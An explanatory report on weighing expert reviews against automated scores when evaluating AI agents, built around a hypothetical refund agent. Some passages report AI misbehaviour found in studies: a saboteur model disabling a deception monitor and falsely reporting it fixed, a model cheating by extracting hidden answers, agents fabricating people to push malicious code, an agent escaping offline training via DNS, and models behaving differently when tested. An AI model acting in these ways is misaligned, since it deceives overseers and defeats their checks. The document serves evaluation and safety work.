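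The refund agent's developer could test a reviewer on a small scale by making a copy of the agent with five known faults, such as a payment tool that accepts any account and a stored note that every broken lamp deserves a refund. It would give the reviewer this copy and a normal one, without saying which was which. The number of planted faults the reviewer missed would indicate how much a real review might miss, and the normal copy would show whether the reviewer tends to raise false alarms. However, the developer can only plant faults it has thought of.

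### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three such agents. One, the investigator, played the game from Marks and colleagues' study. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help show what is happening inside a model. In one example, the agent used these tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing it.

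A single run of the investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It often fixed on an early idea and failed to consider others. Anthropic then ran many copies at once and used another process to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success, and ten would have a 75% chance. Anthropic presumably ran more than four copies, so the copies may have tended to make the same mistake, or the combining process may have failed to identify some right answers.

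The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read.

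Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the 42% may be too high. It also warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident, and that the agents sometimes lose track of long investigations in ways that people would not.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) was a larger experiment with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. A more capable model might do better. The agent had ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. A developer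 who received ten such guesses from an auditor would still have to check them, and at most one would be true.

The best tool had another AI model write many varied texts and collected the target model's continuations. Tools for looking inside the target were less effective, and one meant to push it towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. In Anthropic's earlier work, interpretability tools and searching the training data had been essential. The difference may come from how the researchers planted the flaws. Marks and colleagues' study inspired one of the training methods in *AuditBench*, in which a model learns a behaviour from documents that describe it. Models trained this way were the easiest to audit, and interpretability tools helped with some of them. Models that learned from example conversations were harder to audit. A success rate from one game may therefore be a poor guide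 to how often auditors would find a flaw with a different origin.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool with a lower average success rate can be better for detecting a particular problem. When the agent could read conversations collected by Petri, another auditing program, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 when it could only chat.

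*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated auditor working with a person, whereas the agents discussed so far worked alone. The researchers prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. The automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which variants were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

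The automated auditor's scores and summary reports pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged nearly all the conversations in which the other two misbehaved, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. In one audit conversation, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur rewrote the monitor so that it could no longer detect deception, then reported that the problem was fixed.

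This was a fairly easy test, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The result also depends on one experienced auditor, who co-wrote the study. But Treutlein and colleagues note that the two harmless variants behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder for the automated auditor to distinguish. A shop could apply the same method to the refund agent with little effort by having someone read the 20 conversations that an automated judge scored as most suspicious, instead of relying on the average score.

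### AI agents that review architectures

Kakran and colleagues had AI agents review designs, whereas auditing agents examine how a model behaves. The agents used ATAM, the scenario method described earlier, and its predecessor SAAM, which focuses on how easily engineers can change a system. Four agents working on a shared file played the customer, the manager, the architect and the evaluation team. For example, the manager might propose a scenario that required no downtime during updates, and the architect would check whether the design allowed it. If it didn't, the manager had to revise the scenario.

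They ran this process with three AI models on 39 published reviews, 18 that used ATAM and 21 that used SAAM. Two of the authors then rated the reports from one to five for relevance, coherence, completeness and conciseness. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three models, also rated them. The table gives the average of the four marks.

| Model running the review | SAAM, human raters | SAAM, judging model | ATAM, human raters | ATAM, judging model |
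|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.23 | 3.88 | 4.15 | 4.46 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.18 | 3.97 | 3.76 | 4.17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.76 | 4.35 | 3.78 | 4.44 |

On SAAM, the judging model ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse order of the human raters, so a developer who used only the judge to choose a system for SAAM reviews would have picked the one the raters liked least. Length is a likely reason. Claude generated more than six times as much text as Gemini, and Kakran and colleagues mention that judging models are known to give higher scores to long answers. The human raters gave Claude's SAAM reports 2.96 for conciseness, but the judge gave them 3.89. The judge also ranked Claude first for relevance, while the human raters ranked it last. A bias towards its own output can't explain the reversal, since the judge was Gemini and it ranked Gemini's reports last.

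The agents listed more risks than the original human teams, but they mixed trivial risks with critical ones. Kakran and colleagues say the agents often prioritized details such as mismatched software versions over structural problems. In a review of the refund agent, the warning that the payment tool accepts any account might be number 34 on a list of 60. A long list can also be incomplete. The human raters judged completeness by whether a report included the critical risks the original teams had found, and the average marks were only between 3.2 and 3.9. The paper's headline ratings, 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, appear to be the best individual results, and no single system achieved both.

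The agents sometimes raised new issues. In a case about a missile-defence simulation called Wargame 2000, Claude noted the time and cost of running realistic simulations, which the published human review had not mentioned.

The most expensive runs cost about $0.40. Most took less than five minutes on average, though Claude's SAAM reviews took six and a half. Kakran and colleagues compare this with three to four person-weeks and $5,000 to $10,000 for a human review. They don't count the work of preparing the input and sorting the output, but the saving would be large even if an architect spent a whole day on each.

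It is much less certain that the agents would do as well in a real company. The two authors rated the reports independently, but they had an interest in the result and reported no kappa or similar measure of their agreement. The agents also received unusually clean input. A language model had condensed each published review into a structured summary, which the authors then corrected by hand, adding missing scenarios in seven of the 39 cases and removing invented details in two. Real design documents are often incomplete or contradictory, and the agents had no real customer to question. Some ATAM summaries even included draft scenarios from the original review, which gave the agents part of the answer. All 39 cases had been published, so some of the findings may have been in the models' training data.

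Kakran and colleagues recommend such agents as drafting tools, with a human architect deleting the unimportant risks and writing the recommendations. It would be better still if the architect wrote a short list of risks before reading the draft. Otherwise the agents' list may determine where the architect looks, so that both reviews miss the same risks.

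## Where expert findings and automated scores disagree

Most published evaluations of AI agents contain only one kind of evidence, so they don't allow expert findings to be compared with automated results. An architect can make that comparison by writing a list of risks before reading the one the agents drafted. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers that proposed or applied a way of evaluating agents. It found technical metrics, such as accuracy or speed, in 83% of the papers, safety metrics in 53%, and human-centred metrics, such as trust and ease of use, in 30%. Economic metrics also appeared in 30%. Only 15% of the papers had both technical and human-centred metrics, and 5% followed an agent over time.

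The exact percentages may be unreliable. The paper reports technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones, but the overall figure of 83% can't be lower than both unless the sample included a third group that the paper doesn't mention. The sample also ends in April 2025 and leaves out whatever companies measure privately. Still, the difference between 83% and 30% is probably too large for these problems to explain.

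### Code that passes its tests and fails review

The best direct comparisons of expert findings and automated scores come from software. In many coding benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), an agent receives a description of a fault in a real open-source project and writes a patch to fix it. A program then checks the patch with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this kind of grading with a full review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its patches passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26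 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task.

Four patches are too few to give a reliable rate, and METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) improved on both points in a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 such tasks. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

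The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A 34% acceptance rate, for example, became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 80%. Using METR's averages, the gap would be about 16 points if the rate were 55% and 29 points if it were 80%. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large either way.

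The maintainers were strict partly because of personal taste. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of the ones they rejected needed only small changes. But even when METR counted model patches rated more than 80% of the way there as successes, the models scored only about half as well as they had on the tests.

The results seem to differ mainly because the tests check whether the code fixes the fault, while maintainers also want readable code that doesn't break anything elsewhere. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more patches. Many of the newly passing patches still had poor code quality.

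These results don't prove that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The 24-point gap between test scores and acceptance may not hold for current models, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that had led the field at release.

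### Research that the original authors rejected

Automated grading is harder when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

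They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and another that sought a way to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was meant for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. But the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the second project, the agent tested a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step from a few failures to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

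Agents look much stronger on automated measures of AI research than in expert reviews. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which agents beat human experts at making a small language model train faster, a task where a program can time every attempt. Both results can be correct, because the shadow evaluations also required the agent to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it again.

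That AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the human reviewers' objections. For example, it noted that six failed signals did not prove the agent's conclusion. But it listed serious and minor faults together, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the experiment cannot show whether the agents' AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

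The human reviewers could also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They also co-wrote the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this. Blind conference reviewers would have avoided some of the bias but added noise. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

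The rejections seem sound despite the possible bias, because some of the faults were objective. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The team saw many of the same faults when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. But two research questions are too few to show how often agents would fail at research in general, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more questions and newer models.

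### Experts who found faults in the test

Automated scoring sometimes marks an agent's correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified came out of an expert review in 2024, in which three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team verified every problem they reported.

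Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a detail that the description didn't require, such as a particular name for a new function, so correct code that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but still failed the tests.

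OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, deliberately picking ones that a model often failed, and found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. The Decoder reports the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but the 82 tasks make up 16% of it. If no model could fairly solve any of the 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, leaving little room to measure progress.

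Scores can also be too high, because the answers may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A total score doesn't show how much such recall raised it or faulty tests lowered it.

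METR's maintainers found much less evidence of unfair tests than OpenAI did. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI looked where unfair tests were most likely, and because a faulty test that rejects a wrong patch still gives the correct result.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later audited that one too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, identified 249. The engineers were more likely than the agents to find tests that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark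 was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then, the best models' score on SWE-bench Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 passes. Even if a model had solved every sound task, at least 56 of those passes would be on tasks the agents judged broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. These passes could come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or memories of the original fix. More tasks may be broken, because neither group examined the 445 that the filter had not picked out.

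OpenAI is not a neutral judge of these benchmarks because it competes on them. The Decoder points out that leaked answers can make rivals look better, so a company might have a strategic reason to retire a benchmark. OpenAI did publish examples of the faults, which others can check, and it corrected its own advice in its second audit. Independent engineers would still be better placed to decide which benchmarks the industry should drop.

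### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Experts sometimes have to decide what counts as a success before a program can compute a score. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

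| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the implausibly high upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting these runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also be able to do the task properly, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

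METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the developer, to judge that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. METR's experts were right to set aside their own score, but their conclusion still depended partly on automated scores.

The small number of tasks also limits the measure. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on an online forum, points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train a model on similar tasks and raise its time horizon, perhaps without intending to.

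### Behaviour that a design review would miss

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised action aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

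The institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A design reviewer would have seen the open connection on a diagram and could have recommended closing it, but would have had trouble predicting from the diagram that an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

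A score for completing the challenge would not have revealed this either. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff then used software to help them examine what the agents had done in every run.

The institute had switched off the developers' protective filters, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Most of the unauthorised actions came from one model. The rate of 10 in 122 runs, about 8%, therefore can't be used to estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary use. It does show why repeating a test is useful, because at that rate a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

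### Novices in a biology laboratory

Experts and automated scores can also agree and both be poor guides. By 2025, leading AI models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and many specialists feared that the models would help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the process of making a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

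Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have done anything from reducing the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

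Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than no benefit, though the trial did not establish one.

Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successful people instead of four, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. But they also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial doesn't refute that estimate because the ratio lies within its interval.

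The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This is weak evidence that the revised forecasts are accurate, because all the respondents had seen the same inconclusive result.

The written tests may have been misleading because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended incorrect materials, and people with AI requested the right ones no more often than people without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual work better than text does.

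All three kinds of evidence are old, because the trial ended in August 2025 and AI models have improved a great deal since. The trial's low success rate is little reassurance about current models. A new trial would need more participants or more time, so that enough participants succeed to detect a difference.

### Finding the cause in the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent decides 98% of damaged-goods claims correctly in the developer's test, but a fraud investigator hired by the shop calls it unsafe. The shop can look for the cause of the disagreement before deciding which assessment to trust.

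| Possible cause | How it might arise | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the expert measure different things | The test counts correct decisions, while the investigator worries about the size of the losses | Ask the investigator to judge the test cases by the test's own standard |
| Gamed score | The agent found the expected answers in a file on the test computer | Read the full record of a sample of passes |
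| Faulty test | The expected answers follow a returns policy that the shop has since changed | Have staff decide some of the cases again without seeing the expected answers |
| Expert bias | The investigator distrusts AI or sells a rival product | Mix the agent's decisions with decisions by staff and hide who made them |
| Narrow sample | Nearly all the test claims concern broken lamps, or the investigator looked only at known frauds | Draw new cases at random from recent mail |

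More than one cause may apply. The shop should examine both passes and failures, which reveal different errors. OpenAI's first audit concentrated on tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find unfair tests but a poor way to find lenient ones. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, and they found tests that were too lenient. If the shop checked only the 2% of claims that the refund agent got wrong, it would miss an agent that had copied its answers to the other 98% from the answer file.

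## How expert findings and automated scores are combined in a decision

Once the shop knows why the fraud investigator's findings differ from the developer's test results, it still has to decide whether to let the refund agent handle real mail. It could average the results, block the launch if there is one serious finding, estimate the probability that a fault remains, or ask the developer for a written argument that the agent is safe enough. The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on which method the shop uses. The refund agent's numbers in this section are illustrative.

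### Weighted scores and gates

Suppose the agent decides 95% of test claims correctly, customers rate 90% of its replies as satisfactory, and a security reviewer rates its safety at 0.20 out of 1 because the payment tool accepts any bank account. The shop gives these results weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.785

The pass mark is 0.75, so the agent passes. It would pass with any safety rating of at least 0.025, because the other two results contribute 0.745. If the shop raised the safety weight to 0.25 and scaled down the other two, the agent would narrowly fail, but nobody has evidence that 0.25 is a better weight than 0.2. A weighted score makes sense only where one quality can make up for another, so it doesn't suit this decision, where friendly replies would have to make up for theft.

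With a gate, a sufficiently severe finding blocks the launch until someone closes it, whatever the other scores are. To close the payment finding, the developer would have to restrict refunds to the card used for the order and have the reviewer confirm the change; improving the replies would not be enough. The shop could then use a weighted score to choose between versions that had passed the gate.

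Gates can also block sound agents. If ten reviewers each wrongly block one sound agent in ten, and their errors are independent, about 65% of sound agents will be wrongly blocked at least once. Developers whose sound agents are repeatedly blocked will press reviewers to call their findings minor. The shop should therefore define a blocking finding before the review starts, for example as any way a stranger can obtain money or another customer's details.

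### From a reviewer's flag to a probability

The agent may still have other faults after the shop closes one finding. Suppose 10% of similar agents still have a serious fault at this stage, and a reviewer flags the refund agent's memory because she suspects that a note planted by one email could cause wrong payments later. Her record determines how much her flag should change that 10% estimate. If she flags 60% of faulty agents and 10% of sound ones, her flag has a likelihood ratio of six, meaning it is six times as likely for a faulty agent as for a sound one.

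Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound. The reviewer would flag 60 of the faulty agents and 90 of the sound ones, so 60 of the 150 flagged agents, or 40%, would have a fault. The refund agent then passes an automated attack test that 70% of faulty agents and 95% of sound ones also pass, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 0.74. About 42 of the flagged faulty agents and 86 of the flagged sound ones would pass, so the probability that the refund agent has a fault falls to about 33%.

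The calculation is quicker with odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

(0.10 / 0.90) × 6 × 0.74 ≈ 0.49, and 0.49 / 1.49 ≈ 33%

Passing the test changes the estimate little because most faulty agents also pass. If a fault would cost the shop $20,000, a 33% chance of a fault means an expected loss of about $6,600. Spending $2,000 on a closer look at the memory would be worthwhile if it were likely to find the fault. The ratios are the weak point of this calculation because few reviewers have a known record. Tests with planted faults, described earlier, could supply one, though five faults would give only a rough figure.

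### Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reviewers and tests err independently. Suppose a second reviewer with the same track record also flags the memory, before anyone runs the test. The probability rises from 40% to 80% if she worked separately and her errors are independent of the first reviewer's, but it stays at 40% if she deferred to the first report.

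Automated tests have the same problem. If ten tests were independent, passing all of them with a ratio of 0.74 each would cut the probability that the agent is faulty from 40% to about 3%. But if all ten use the same attack phrases, a faulty agent that passes one will probably pass them all, so the probability should stay near 33%, where it was after one pass.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that most current risk models assume, with little justification, that their estimates are independent. Correcting for this is laborious because any pair of estimates might be related, and five estimates form ten pairs while ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

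### The rule of three

An agent can pass every run of a test and still fail fairly often in use. If the refund agent's true failure rate were 1.5%, it would still pass 200 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time. A clean record of 200 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 1.5%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of runs. If thieves sent the shop 2,000 emails in a year, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 30 thefts, or $2,850 at $95 each.

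The rule assumes that the test emails resemble the ones thieves will send and that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a faulty agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it passes as often as a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the shop learns nothing from the pass.

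Testing alone also can't establish very low failure rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight happen less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers also have to argue from the design.

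### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such cases long before AI companies did. For the refund agent, a short one might look like this:

- Main claim: for the next six months, with the present model and a limit of 100 dollars, wrong payments will cost the shop less than $500 a month.
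- Claim about theft: a stranger cannot direct money to another account. The evidence is the payment tool's code, which accepts only the card on the order, and 200 attack emails without a theft.
- Claim about false complaints: the agent rarely pays for damage that never happened. The evidence is a sample of 300 claims that staff decided again without seeing the agent's decisions.
- Claim about response: staff notice unusual losses within a day. The evidence is a drill in which the developer made ten wrong payments on purpose.
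- Argument: all money leaves through the payment tool, so theft and false complaints cover the main ways to lose it, and the daily check limits whatever gets past the other controls.

Expert findings and automated scores both serve here as evidence for particular claims. The reviewer tries to defeat the argument. She might find contrary evidence, such as a shared staff password that lets anyone change the card on an order. She might accept the evidence but consider it insufficient, because the 300 claims all date from May and fraud peaks after Christmas. Or she might notice that the agent can also issue gift vouchers, which gives it another way to pay out money. The developer then has to change the design, collect more evidence or make a narrower claim.

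Some researchers assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If the main claim depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. If each is 99% likely, it is about 90%. Murray and colleagues note this difficulty and warn that simple ways of combining probabilities often assume the claims are independent when that is doubtful. In the refund agent's case, for example, one stolen staff account could defeat both the card check and the daily monitoring.

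A safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. A safety case for a training run would need claims about containment and response, and a later incident indicates how a reviewer could challenge both. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about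 another two and a half hours. Claims that the agent could not reach the internet and that staff would stop a run within an hour of an alert would both have been false.

### Asking experts for numbers

Many of the probabilities in these calculations have never been measured. In structured expert elicitation, a facilitator asks several experts the same precisely worded question, collects their private estimates and reasons, lets them compare answers, and then collects revised estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the organisers average the final estimates instead of pressing the experts to agree.

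The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company with a language model's help. They saw five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, whose fastest human solve times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of success without a model. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the benchmark's hardest puzzles.

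These figures come from very few people. The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question, and then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle. One first put the chance at 75% for the easiest puzzle, then lowered it to 30% after the discussion.

The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with modest skills. The other thought that the puzzles were too tidy to resemble real malware work. More puzzles would not have settled this, so Murray and colleagues recommend studies that measure what people achieve with and without a model. Similarly, two fraud experts might agree that the refund agent resisted 200 test emails but disagree about whether real thieves write such emails.

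In their later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues estimate a whole risk by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. Each input is a range, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges to show how much the yearly loss could vary. For the refund agent, if 20 thieves each sent 100 emails a year, with a 1% success rate and a loss of $95 per theft, the yearly loss would be $1,900. If a new attack tool doubled both the number of emails and the success rate, the loss would be four times as high, so a calculation that treated the two as independent would underestimate losses in the worst years.

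### Panels of language models

A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months, so researchers have tried using language models as panellists. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. They first had the panels estimate how well AI agents had done on three security benchmarks with known results. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the ranges that panellists gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so such a range is not a reliable guide to the worst case.

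Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware study. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of the more worried group. That closeness is weak evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows which group was right.

In a second study, on ransomware, discussion reduced the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5. The difference between models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Five copies of one model are therefore more like one expert than five, and their agreement after a discussion should be given little weight.

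The models' written reasons were useful, though, for finding a misunderstanding in a question about the size of a ransom. The briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays at all, and most of the panellists multiplied the two and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz saw this in the reasons, reworded the question and ran it again. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates then came within 6% of the human experts' median. Reconvening a human panel to correct one question would have been much harder.

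Differences between human and simulated experts' estimates can grow when a risk model combines several of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, reports that human experts expected much larger rises in total ransomware risk than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Multiplying four estimates that are each 1.8 times as high would produce a gap of that size.

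Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate the risks of language models is circular, and that a more capable model might bias its answers. They recommend combining such panels with human oversight. They also note that risk models with very different totals may still rank the possible remedies in the same order. The shop could then use the ranking to decide what to fix first, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because no list of scenarios is complete, the totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

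### Threshold judgements at Anthropic

Anthropic uses capability thresholds as gates, and its own staff judge whether a model has crossed them. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes tests of safeguards, honesty and the ability to sabotage work. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the next thresholds for automating AI research or for helping to build weapons. Benchmarks alone could not rule out that it had, so the decision rested partly on expert judgement and internal surveys.

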